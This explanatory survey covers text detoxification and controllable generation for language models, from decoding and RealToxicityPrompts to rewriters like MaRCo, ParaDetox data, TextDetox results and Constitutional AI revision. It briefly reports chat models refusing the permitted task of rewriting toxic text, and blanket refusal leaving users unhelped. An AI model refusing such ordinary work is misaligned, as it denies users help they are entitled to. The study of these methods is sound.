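# Text style transfer and controllable generation for keeping language models away from unsafe content

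## Unsafe text and the points at which it can be changed

A large language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives. It learns to do this from vast collections of web pages, some of which contain insults, slurs and dangerous advice, so its own output sometimes contains them too. Researchers deal with this in two broad ways. Text style transfer rewrites a text after the model has produced it, changing the style but keeping the meaning, and is called detoxification when it turns toxic text into neutral text. Controllable generation steers the model while it produces the text.

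Much of the early work in both families dealt with tone, such as politeness, formality and the sentiment of product reviews. A method that does very well on offensive wording, which is largely a matter of tone, can be useless against dangerous content, which mostly does not depend on tone.

### How a language model produces text

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate step picks one token and adds it to the prefix, and then the model runs again. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these small steps:

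P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Controllable generation adds a condition C, such as "non-toxic", to each factor, which becomes p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, C). The hard part is making the text satisfy C without ruining its fluency and usefulness.

Decoding is the step that picks each token. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard methods. Greedy search always takes the most probable token and tends to produce flat, repetitive text. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p, so the set grows when many words would fit and shrinks when one word is obvious. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the whole probability distribution.

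Top-p sampling does not make the output safe, because it removes only improbable words, and after some prefixes an insult is quite probable. Sampling is also random, so the same prompt can yield twenty harmless continuations and then a vile one, and a single clean answer is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Rude wording and harmful content

*Toxicity* means rude, abusive or hateful wording, as people judge it or as a classifier scores it. Much of the research uses Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) quotes Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion.

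*Harmful content* means claims, instructions or advice that can do damage, however polite the wording. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines harm as a real-world effect on people, which a benchmark's metrics can only approximate.

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) gives "You're just being a real dummy" as an example of openly unsafe output. The reply is rude, but it probably does no worse than annoy the user. A friendly, fluent reply can be more dangerous. An invented example is "So glad you're feeling better! You can stop taking your heart tablets now, no need to bother the doctor," which could kill a user who followed it. The paper's taxonomy has a separate class for this sort of advice, "unauthorized expertise", which covers medical or legal suggestions from a bot with no qualifications.

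*Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of text that would physically hurt someone who followed it. *Overtly unsafe* text is explicitly violent. *Covertly unsafe* text, such as the heart tablets example, has no violent wording, so a reader has to reason one step further to see the danger.

Rudeness is only a small part of what makes text unsafe. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts over 330,000 question-and-answer pairs into 14 categories of harm, and offensive language shares one category with hate speech. The other thirteen include financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and misinformation, all of which can be written politely. Raters judged each question and answer together, because a good answer can neutralise a harmful question. The dataset also ranks helpfulness separately from harmlessness, so an accurate,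 thorough answer about making an illegal drug counts as both helpful and extremely harmful. Scoring the politeness of each sentence misses all this, so *Representation Noising* (2024) does not use Perspective API to judge whether a question-and-answer pair is harmful.

Harmless sentences can also be mistaken for toxic ones when they are read without their context. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a programmer who writes, "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed."

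### Style, content and attribute

*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) gives the usual definitions of content as what a text conveys and style as how it conveys it. An *attribute* is a property that a method tries to set, such as "non-toxic" or "safe". Style transfer means learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of a new text t′ given the original text t and the desired attribute s. The paper's example turns "Please, let us know of your needs" into "What do you want?" Controllable generation in the broader sense continues a prompt and has no original t to stay faithful to.

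Researchers usually define style by taking two sets of text with different labels and treating whatever separates them as the style, rather than starting from a theory. Many early systems used positive and negative reviews as the two sets. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018), in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, object that "this place has great candy" and "this place has awful candy" share a style and differ in meaning. Calling sentiment a style implies that "this place has candy" carries all the meaning and that "great" adds none.

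This leads to bad scores. For example, if a system adds up one penalty for lost meaning and another for the wrong style, "this place has cotton candy" can score better than "that fella sells awful caramels" as a negative version of the original, simply because the first shares more words with it. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov propose a stricter condition, that something is a style only if a writer could express any meaning in it.

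Toxic text can sometimes be made polite without changing its content. This is easy with "Shut the damn door", but it only works for "You are an idiot" if the speaker's contempt doesn't count as content. People who evaluate detoxification roughly assume that it doesn't. *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023) instructs raters to count the content as preserved when "person" replaces "idiot", on the ground that some change of meaning is unavoidable. This convention is workable, but it means that a detoxified insult can get a high content score even though some of its meaning has changed.

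### One rude reply, treated four ways

A user asks a chatbot why the printer won't print. The model's reply is: "It isn't plugged in, you idiot."

A system could refuse and show "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" instead. Such phrases were so regular in 2023 that *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) detected refusals by matching openings such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A refusal removes the plug along with the insult, and Ji and colleagues complain that blanket rejection leaves the user with an unhelpful assistant.

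Masking gives "It isn't plugged in, you \*\*\*\*\*." The user gets the information and a fair idea of the insult. *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021) includes a similar baseline that deletes every word on a list of rude words. Deletion preserves the content well unless a deleted word carried some of it, but no list is complete, and people keep inventing new insults.

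Rewriting this reply gives "It isn't plugged in," which is clearly the best outcome here. Rewriting is also the most demanding option, because the rewriter must identify the purpose of the original sentence. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) explains that a rewrite has to preserve the non-toxic meaning, whereas controlled generation needs only some non-toxic continuation.

Prevention during decoding works on an unfinished sentence. Suppose the prefix is "It isn't plugged in, you" and the next-token probabilities (invented here) are 0.40 for "idiot", 0.20 for "fool", 0.25 for "know" and 0.15 for other harmless words. A crude filter sets "idiot" to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. The chance of an insult drops from 0.60 to 0.33, but the chance of "fool" rises from 0.20 to 0.33. A better method would lower the probability of both insults. Even then, it couldn't change the "you" already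 generated, and it would have no finished reply whose meaning it could check against.

When the same four treatments are applied to the advice about heart tablets, refusal works, but masking does nothing because there are no rude words to mask. A rewriter that preserves the meaning returns equally bad advice in equally polite language; whether any rewrite could make such content safe is a separate question. Decoding control helps only if its signal responds to danger and not just to tone.

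Behind these treatments lie four places where a developer can intervene:

- **Training.** The developer changes the model's weights, with cleaner text, labelled examples or rewards for good answers. The effect then applies to every answer, at no extra cost per answer.
- **Hidden activations.** Between prefix and probabilities, the model computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer. Adding a suitable vector to them can shift the output toward an attribute and leaves the weights alone.
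- **Word choice.** The developer adjusts the next-token probabilities themselves, as in the filter above.
- **Finished text.** The developer checks, masks, rewrites or replaces the answer before the user sees it.

Liang and colleagues count prompting as another option, in which an instruction such as "be polite" becomes part of the prefix. The options open to a developer depend a good deal on their access to the model. Anyone can edit finished text, even from a model that someone else runs. Reweighting words requires the model's word probabilities, and the first two options require access to the model's internals.

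### From rewriting posts to training chatbots

Offensive language became a style transfer problem in 2018 with *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*. Nogueira dos Santos, Melnyk and Padhi (2018) argued that readers might prefer a polite version of a post to a deleted one, and that someone about to post abuse might accept a polite alternative if the site offered it. From 2019, researchers increasingly turned to steering the generator itself. CTRL (2019) uses a control token at the start of the text to select the kind of text it produces. PPLM uses the gradients of an attribute classifier to adjust an ordinary model's hidden activations during decoding. Later, developers trained chat models to decline unsafe requests, which moved much of the work back into training and broadened the focus from rude words to harmful content.

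The 2018 experiments scored rewrites with the three measurements that still dominate this kind of work:

- *Style accuracy* is the share of rewrites that a classifier assigns to the target style.
- *Content similarity* is how close the rewrite stays to the original in meaning, which researchers usually compute by comparing vector representations of the two texts.
- *Fluency* is how natural the rewrite reads; a common stand-in is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text, where lower is better.

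*A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues, 2024) lists style, content preservation and fluency as the field's main dimensions. Each is easy to satisfy alone. A system that copies its input scores perfectly on content, and one that always outputs the same pleasant word scores perfectly on style. Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues showed the trade-off on Twitter posts by removing the two components that kept their system's rewrites close to the original. Style accuracy rose from 99.63% to 100%, but content similarity fell from 0.947 to 0.876 and perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, rose from 163 to 752. Even the full system tended to replace every swear word with "big", which produced "what big century are you living in?" Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues acknowledged that it could handle only offence that sits in particular words.

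### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the test that shaped the field for generation in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from a corpus of English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's 0-to-1 toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or higher and count as toxic; about 77,000 count as non-toxic. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens using top-p sampling (p = 0.9) and scored each one with Perspective API.

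Two metrics summarise the result, and both use only the highest toxicity score among each prompt's 25 continuations. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the average of these highest scores across prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts whose highest score is at least 0.5. If three prompts have highest scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.57 and the toxicity probability is two thirds.

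| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

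The paper became famous for the finding in the last column that roughly half of the innocuous prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. GPT-3 did no better than GPT-2, though it is more than a thousand times larger. Banning a list of swear words, the crude filter from the printer example, lowered GPT-2's figure only from 0.48 to 0.43.

The "innocuous" prompts are natural text, but they are not a random sample of what people type. Half of the original sentences scored as toxic but far fewer of the prompts did, so more than a third of the non-toxic prompts must be the clean first halves of toxic sentences. Some of the hardest prompts end in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

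The 0.48 figure is the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 draws, not the share of GPT-2's output that is toxic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) drew one continuation per prompt from the same small GPT-2 and found that 4.2% of continuations of non-toxic prompts scored in the toxic range. If every prompt carried that same risk, 25 draws would produce at least one toxic continuation about 66% of the time. The original figure is lower, which suggests that the risk is concentrated in certain prompts. The comparison is rough because Jigsaw retrained Perspective API between the two studies, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a later rescoring that cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%. New scores will soon be impossible to get, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December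 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

Researchers still report the same two metrics but sometimes define them differently. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) compared small open models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.84 to 0.56 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.86 to 0.66 for Mistral 7B. They describe toxicity probability as an average score rather than a share of prompts, so their figures are useful for comparing those models with each other but should not be compared with the 2020 figures.

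## Rewriting toxic sentences in neutral language

The simplest way to build a rewriter would be to train it like a machine translation model, using many toxic sentences, each paired with a neutral version. Such pairs, called parallel data, rarely occur naturally because people who post insults don't usually post civil versions too. For several years, rewriters therefore had to learn from separate, unpaired collections of toxic and neutral text. When researchers paid people to write pairs, the share of good rewrites roughly doubled.

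### Learning from two piles of text

Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues used an existing offensive-language classifier to sort posts from Twitter and Reddit into offensive and inoffensive sets. The Twitter training data had about 59,000 offensive posts and nearly two million inoffensive ones. Their system has an encoder, which turns a sentence and its style label into a series of hidden states, and a decoder, which turns those states into a sentence in a requested style. A classifier then predicts the style of the result.

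If the requested style is the original one, the decoder should reproduce its input, and training penalises any difference. If the requested style is the other one, there is no correct answer to compare with. Training uses two substitutes:

- The classifier penalises the decoder when the new sentence still looks offensive.
- The system translates the new sentence back into the offensive style and pays a penalty if it fails to recover the original. It can only recover the original if the polite version kept enough of the content.

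The decoder also has an attention mechanism, which gives it access to individual input words as it generates text and so makes them easy to copy. Attention and the back-translation step are the two components whose removal greatly reduced content preservation and fluency in the Twitter experiment.

On Reddit data, the classifier judged 99.54% of the rewrites inoffensive, compared with 87.66% for an earlier general-purpose style transfer system, and the rewrites also stayed closer to the originals. But the same classifier had labelled the training data, so the 99.54% measures agreement with that classifier, and any insult it doesn't recognise counts as clean. The rewrites are less impressive than the score. The system turned "bros before hoes" into "bros before money", and changed a hope that somebody would "pay out the ass" to "pay out the state".

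### Masking words and guiding a paraphraser

By 2021, researchers could start from large models that already wrote fluent English. In *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021) used them in two rewriters that became the standard baselines.

CondBERT rewrites a toxic sentence by replacing individual words. A simple classifier gives each word in the vocabulary a toxicity weight, and the system masks the words that look toxic. BERT, a model trained to guess missing words, then fills the gaps with inoffensive substitutes. CondBERT can put several words into one gap, which helps when no single polite word fits.

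ParaGeDi rewrites the whole sentence using a general-purpose paraphraser, a model that restates a sentence in other words. A small language model trained on text labelled toxic or neutral steers the paraphraser's choice of each word toward neutral language.

CondBERT can't fix an insult that uses only ordinary words, and it has to replace a toxic word even when that word was the whole point of the sentence. ParaGeDi can restructure a sentence, but each word it chooses freely adds a risk of changing what the writer meant.

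### Finding toxic words without a list

The sentence "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton" is toxic because it is a racist joke about slavery, but no list of rude words would include "cotton". *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* addresses such cases by replacing the list with two language models whose predictions differ. Hallinan, Liu and colleagues started with BART, a model trained to restore damaged text. They trained one copy on a million non-toxic comments to make an expert, and another on 100,000 overtly toxic comments to make an anti-expert.

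MaRCo hides each token of the sentence in turn and asks both models what belongs in the gap. Call the expert's probabilities P⁺ and the anti-expert's P⁻. The disagreement at position i is

dᵢ = ½ KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose that at one position the expert gives insults a probability of 0.10 and the anti-expert gives them 0.70 (these numbers are invented, and all other words are lumped together). The disagreement is then about 0.91. At a dull position where the two figures are 0.05 and 0.08, it is under 0.01. MaRCo divides every dᵢ by the average for the sentence and masks the tokens that exceed a threshold.

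MaRCo may still keep a word it has masked. To write the new sentence, it gives the full original to an unmodified BART and the masked version to the expert and anti-expert. For each possible next word, it adds the expert's score to BART's and subtracts the anti-expert's. BART tends to copy the original, so if the expert's and anti-expert's scores differ too little to overcome that tendency, the original word stays. A harmless word masked by mistake can therefore survive. In the cotton example, the difference was large enough and the sentence became "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that up", while CondBERT and ParaGeDi both kept the word "cotton".

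Hallinan and colleagues tested the three systems on quotes from a blog about microaggressions (small everyday slights against a group), on biased Reddit posts, and on hate speech that people had written to fool a classifier. The automatic toxicity scores come from Perspective API. On the microaggressions, MaRCo lowered average toxicity from 0.272 to 0.141, compared with 0.148 for CondBERT and 0.172 for ParaGeDi. The starting score of 0.272 means that Perspective API barely detected the problem in the original quotes, so its scores are weak evidence of whether the rewrites removed it.

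The human comparison is stronger evidence. Raters comparing pairs of rewrites chose MaRCo's as less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. They judged only toxicity and grammar, though, and some of the rewrites are odd. "Just talk like a white person" becomes "Just talk like a good person", and a complaint about living near so many black people becomes one about living near so many people.

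### Paying people to write the pairs

Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, got around the lack of parallel data by buying it. They split the work into three small jobs on a crowdsourcing site:

1. A worker rewrites a toxic sentence so that it isn't offensive and means the same. The worker can also answer that the text can't be rewritten.
2. Other workers see the original and the rewrite and say whether they mean the same.
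3. Other workers see only the rewrite and say whether it contains offence or swear words.

Workers on the first job are paid for a rewrite only if it passes both checks, and for answering "can't rewrite" only if at least one other worker gave the same answer. Several people label each item in the two checks, and the dataset keeps only labels with an estimated confidence above 90%. The process needs no expert review, which keeps the cost down. The whole English dataset cost $811.55, or about seven cents per successfully rewritten sentence.

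Of 21,000 toxic sentences, 12,610 received at least one accepted rewrite. Workers succeeded with about 71% of the Reddit sentences and 66% of the Twitter ones, but only 44% of those from Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments. Common swear words account for 28% of the edits on Reddit and 22% on Twitter, but only 3% in the Jigsaw sentences. People evidently find it much easier to remove a swear word than to rephrase an insult made of ordinary words, and models trained on their rewrites probably will too.

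Most workers changed as little as possible, with an average of 1.36 edits per sentence, and they mostly shortened the sentences. Some went too far and replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. A model trained on those pairs could learn to avoid such words too, which would be unhelpful in a news discussion.

Logacheva and colleagues then trained BART on the pairs. To compare it with the older systems, six language researchers judged rewrites of 200 test sentences for toxicity, meaning and fluency. The table shows the share of rewrites that passed each test, the share that passed all three, and each system's rewrite of one fairly mild sentence, "your types of examples are idiotic".

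| System | Its rewrite | Non-toxic | Same meaning | Fluent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting swear words | "your types of examples are." | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| CondBERT | "your types of examples are very interesting." | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| ParaGeDi | "Your types of examples are weird." | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | "Your types of examples are not good." | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

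Deleting "idiotic" leaves the sentence unfinished after "examples are". CondBERT masks the word and replaces it with an inoffensive phrase that fits, "very interesting". Because the masked word was the only sign that the writer disliked the examples, the criticism becomes praise. ParaGeDi processes the whole sentence and gets closer to the original meaning, although "weird" is a different complaint. The trained BART keeps the judgement and removes the abuse.

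Detoxifying a sentence can also change its meaning. When the input is a comment that the economies of Venezuela and Iraq are "still shit", CondBERT's rewrite says that they "still exist today" and ParaGeDi's says that they are "still intact". The trained BART's rewrite keeps the criticism, saying that they "are still bad". ParaGeDi can even reverse a sentence's meaning, as when it turned a defiant refusal to obey into "I'll do what you say."

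The trained BART removes toxicity less reliably than CondBERT and ParaGeDi. Human judges found 17% of its rewrites still toxic, against 6% or 7% for the two older systems. Someone who cared only about removing abuse, and not about preserving the writer's meaning, might well prefer them. The test also makes all four systems look better than they are, because Logacheva and colleagues had removed the sentences that nobody could detoxify.

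In the human evaluation, the trained BART succeeded five times as often as CondBERT, but automatic scores showed little of this difference. The usual joint score, J, multiplies style accuracy, content similarity and fluency. CondBERT and ParaGeDi each scored 0.62, and the trained BART scored 0.68, slightly above the human rewrites at 0.66.

Logacheva and colleagues also searched an existing collection of English paraphrases for pairs in which only one version was toxic, had workers check 6,000 candidates, and kept 1,393. Even when trained on only these few pairs, BART passed all three human tests on 50% of sentences, which was still better than ParaGeDi.

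### Letting language models write the pairs

The work costs only seven cents a sentence in English, but somebody has to organise it again for each new language. Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko extended the three-job method to other languages in *MultiParaDetox*, and the resulting public training sets have only 400 pairs per language. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) tried to fill the gap by having language models write 4,000 pairs each for German, Spanish, French and Russian.

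Researchers gave nine openly available models sentences that people had already marked as toxic, along with a few example rewrites. Many chat models refuse to rewrite toxic text, so a filter removed refusals, as well as rewrites that barely reduced the toxicity. From the remaining candidates, the researchers kept those with the highest product of style accuracy and content similarity. This ranking also catches failures that the filter misses, because copying the input scores badly on style and refusing scores badly on content. Qwen 2.5 supplied more of the accepted rewrites than any other model, though its answers occasionally included Chinese text.

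To test the data, Moskovskiy and colleagues trained mT0-XL, a multilingual model with three billion parameters, on different sets of pairs. These are the joint scores:

| Training data or method | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 human-written pairs per language | 0.446 | 0.344 | 0.472 |
| 400 synthetic pairs per language | 0.460 | 0.402 | 0.475 |
| All synthetic pairs | 0.482 | 0.470 | 0.546 |
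| Qwen 2.5, prompted with ten examples | 0.402 | 0.443 | 0.428 |
| Deleting words on a list | 0.362 | 0.319 | 0.255 |
| Human rewrites | 0.733 | 0.709 | 0.732 |

Models trained on synthetic pairs did slightly better than models trained on the same number of human pairs in German and Russian, and clearly better in Spanish. Some of that advantage may be artificial, since Moskovskiy and colleagues chose the synthetic pairs partly by the same kinds of scores used in the test. But GPT-4o, acting as a separate judge, also chose the rewrites of the model trained on all the synthetic data in 59% of comparisons and those of the model trained on human pairs in 19%, with the rest tied. The synthetic set was ten times larger in that comparison, so the result mainly shows that having much more data can outweigh somewhat lower quality.

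The large gap to the human rewrites, around 0.2 to 0.25, probably overstates the real difference, because the fluency part of this score measures overlap with the human reference. Human rewrites presumably match themselves perfectly, while a good rewrite in different words loses points.

Models can also write pairs for hate speech. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) gave all three crowdsourcing jobs to GPT-4o-mini and obtained 8,276 pairs of hateful text and its rewrite. On this data, CondBERT scored 0.05 for fluency and ParaGeDi 0.62, so CondBERT's method of replacing single words seems to work even worse on hate speech than on ordinary rudeness.

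### The TextDetox competitions

The broadest comparison of rewriters comes from TextDetox, a public competition in which teams rewrite the same toxic sentences and the organisers score the results. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition, which covered English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. The rules limit toxicity to vulgar or profane wording and exclude hateful messages that directly insult people or groups. A high score therefore shows that a system can clean up swearing in a message that also has meaningful non-toxic content, but not that it can handle threats, sarcasm or dangerous advice.

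The final ranking in 2024 used human judgements because the organisers didn't trust automatic scores to decide it. The entry that led the automatic ranking (0.52) came second in the human evaluation (0.74). Its developers fine-tuned a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, using training data they had expanded by machine translation. Protasov (2024), in *PAN 2024 Multilingual TextDetox*, came third in the human evaluation after testing several model types and combinations of training data.

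*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the task added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English usually written in Latin letters. Teams got 400 training pairs for each of the nine old languages and none for the six new ones, so for those they had to rely on what their systems had learned elsewhere. Each language had 600 test sentences.

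Dang and D'Elia (2025) won the automatic ranking in both groups of languages with the system described in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*. They started from Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and trained small add-on matrices equal to 0.55% of its size, which took about three hours. They had 3,600 human-written pairs. For the six new languages, they machine-translated all of these pairs and later added rewrites from their own model.

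The system receives each toxic sentence along with the three most similar toxic sentences from the training data, their rewrites, and a list of the slurs and swear words that a simple detector found in the input. The prompt lists four steps for the model: identify the toxic parts, work out what the sentence means, rewrite it neutrally, and check the result.

| System | Nine languages with training pairs | Six languages without | Amharic | Tatar |
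|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemDetox | 0.685 | 0.643 | 0.446 | 0.556 |
| Organisers' mT0 baseline | 0.675 | 0.572 | 0.491 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4, prompted without examples | 0.637 | 0.579 | 0.412 | 0.468 |
| Deleting words on a list | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.461 | 0.573 |

The lead over the mT0 baseline in the first column is only 0.01, and there's reason to doubt even that. Dang and D'Elia write that their system produced three candidates for each sentence and submitted the one with the highest joint score, which they calculated using the human reference. New messages have no human reference, so the system would probably score lower in real use. The lead of 0.07 in the languages without training pairs is less likely to come from this selection alone, though it may account for some of it.

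Their abstract also overstates the gain from prompting. It reports gains of 0.081 from examples in the prompt and 0.088 from step-by-step instructions, but both are measured against a bare four-billion-parameter model, and most of the gain came from switching to the 12-billion-parameter one. Adding examples to the small model raised its score by 0.022 in the languages with training pairs and lowered it by 0.015 in the others. The step-by-step instructions added 0.007, and fine-tuning then added another 0.04 to 0.05. They did not separately test the list of marked swear words, so this work doesn't show how much it helps a rewriter to know in advance which words are the problem.

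After the competition, the organisers rescored the entries with a language model they had trained on the human judgements from 2024. On this measure, GemDetox dropped to third place in both groups, counting the human rewrites as an entry. It averaged 0.767 across all fifteen languages, against 0.823 for the human rewrites.

That average covers large differences between languages. In Tatar, GemDetox scored 0.495 and the human rewrites scored 0.780. In Hinglish, the scores were 0.592 and 0.887. In French, the model judge scored GemDetox far higher than the human rewrites, at 0.889 to 0.724. A native speaker with a doctorate in computational linguistics wrote those French sentences by hand, so this result is a bit hard to believe. The judge was trained on ratings in the nine older languages, which did not include French.

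### Where rewriting fails in smaller languages

In Amharic and Tatar, deleting words on a list scored higher than the competition's winning system. For Tatar, however, the ranks printed next to the scores place the winning system above deletion, so one of the figures may be wrong. Deletion is crude, but it doesn't require the system to generate text in either language.

The difficulty is apparently in the writing. Dang and D'Elia read 150 rewrites per language and found that roughly 30% of the Amharic ones were ungrammatical or meaningless. Amharic had 400 human-written pairs, as English did, so a lack of pairs can't be the whole explanation. The underlying model's Amharic is probably too weak, and its score in that language fell from 0.47 to 0.45 during development, while Tatar and Hinglish, which started lower, gained more than 0.1 each. Across the fifteen languages, the resources available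 for a language accounted for two thirds of the variation in scores, though fifteen is a small sample.

Detoxification systems also have gaps in major languages, particularly with regional slang. One Spanish writer used a common vulgar phrase to complain that "mi perra" had run off with her stuffed toy. "Perra" can mean either "female dog" or "bitch", and given the toy, the writer almost certainly meant a dog. The system missed the vulgar phrase but took "perra" for an insult and changed it to "novia" (girlfriend).

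Other rewrites are still abusive, but milder. The system replaced a word meaning "sluts" with "idiots" in a French sentence and softened an Italian insult in the same way. In the Hebrew data, much of which is political argument, it sometimes removed legitimate criticism and sometimes left hostility in.

### Prompted models against trained rewriters

A specially trained rewriter may be unnecessary if a general chat model can rewrite a rude sentence on request. In *GPT-DETOX*, Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024) made the case for prompting a general model instead. With some example rewrites in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo outperformed the best earlier systems, including trained ones, on the ParaDetox test and roughly matched them on another dataset, APPDIA.

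In later comparisons, trained models generally did better than prompted ones. Moskovskiy and colleagues prompted eight open models of up to 32 billion parameters with ten examples each, and their trained mT0-XL beat all of them in all three languages. In German and Spanish, Mistral Nemo did worse than deleting rude words. In TextDetox 2025, GPT-4 scored about 0.05 to 0.06 lower than GemDetox on average, although it scored higher in Spanish.

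mT0-XL probably beat models of the kind that had written its training data because that data was filtered. A prompted model gets one attempt, and refusing or copying the input counts against it. mT0-XL was trained only on the best of several attempts, with refusals removed, so it learned to rewrite the input every time.

These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The GPT-4 in the competition dates from June 2023 and was given no examples, and the open models are from 2024. Newer models are far better with smaller languages and slang, where the failures were concentrated, and I doubt a three-billion-parameter rewriter would beat them today. A small trained rewriter still has the advantage of needing little compute to run on every message.

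### Rewriting what people say to each other

All of these tests used sentences that people had written, mostly on social networks and forums. The most visible recent application is on the games platform Roblox, which introduced live rephrasing of profanity in players' chat in March 2026. The results above apply more directly to this feature than to chatbots, because it edits people's messages rather than a model's output.

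A rewriter that garbles a chatbot's answer gives the user a worse answer, but one that garbles a player's message shows other people something the player never said, under that player's name. An example is the dog owner whose rewritten message describes a badly behaved girlfriend. Moskovskiy and colleagues think that a rewriter should suggest a politer alternative and let the writer decide. Dang and D'Elia worry that heavy-handed rewriting will feel like censorship, especially to minorities who use these platforms to voice dissent. Their own system tends to delete political criticism in Hebrew, which suggests that they are right to worry.

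## Rewriting a chatbot's answer before the user sees it

A rewriter that edits somebody's social media post has to keep what that person meant. A chatbot's operator has more freedom, because it can change what an answer says as well as how it says it. The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. The model drafts a complete answer, and the system holds it back.
2. A detector checks the draft. This is often a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe.
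3. If the draft fails, a rewriter produces a new answer from the draft and the user's question.
4. The user gets the new answer, or the draft if it passed.

The extra freedom matters most when harmful content is already polite, like the advice to stop taking heart tablets. A rewriter that works from the question can keep the friendly tone and tell the user to stay on the tablets until they've spoken to a doctor. This answers the user, but it is no longer style transfer because it reverses the draft's meaning.

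Current models seem able to rewrite unsafe answers into safe ones. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a paper on cleaning training data, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite turned bad medical advice into safe and substantive advice, and a judge model rated only 0.8% of the rewrites as bad. But every original answer in that set was bad, so the system didn't need a detector to pick out which ones to rewrite.

### Critique and revision

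Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had one model do both the checking and the rewriting. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for the job. The process then runs as follows:

1. An instruction asks the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its last answer. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
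2. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
3. The new answer takes the place of the draft, and the process can start again.

Each round uses one of 16 written principles, picked at random, to guide the critique and revision. These principles are the "constitution" of the title. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the prompts also include worked examples.

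Bai and colleagues scored the answers with preference models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. With every revision, the harmlessness score rose and the helpfulness score fell. The score from a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons rose. The wifi example suggests why helpfulness suffers, since the only helpful part of the draft was the name of the app, which was also the harmful part.

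Most of the benefit probably comes from the first revision, which almost always removed most of the harmful content. Later improvements were harder to see by reading the answers. The preference scores kept rising, but they become less reliable at the high end, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

Having the model critique its draft before revising it clearly helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions that followed were generally less harmful than the drafts. Bai and colleagues kept the step because the critiques may give some insight into the model's reasoning.

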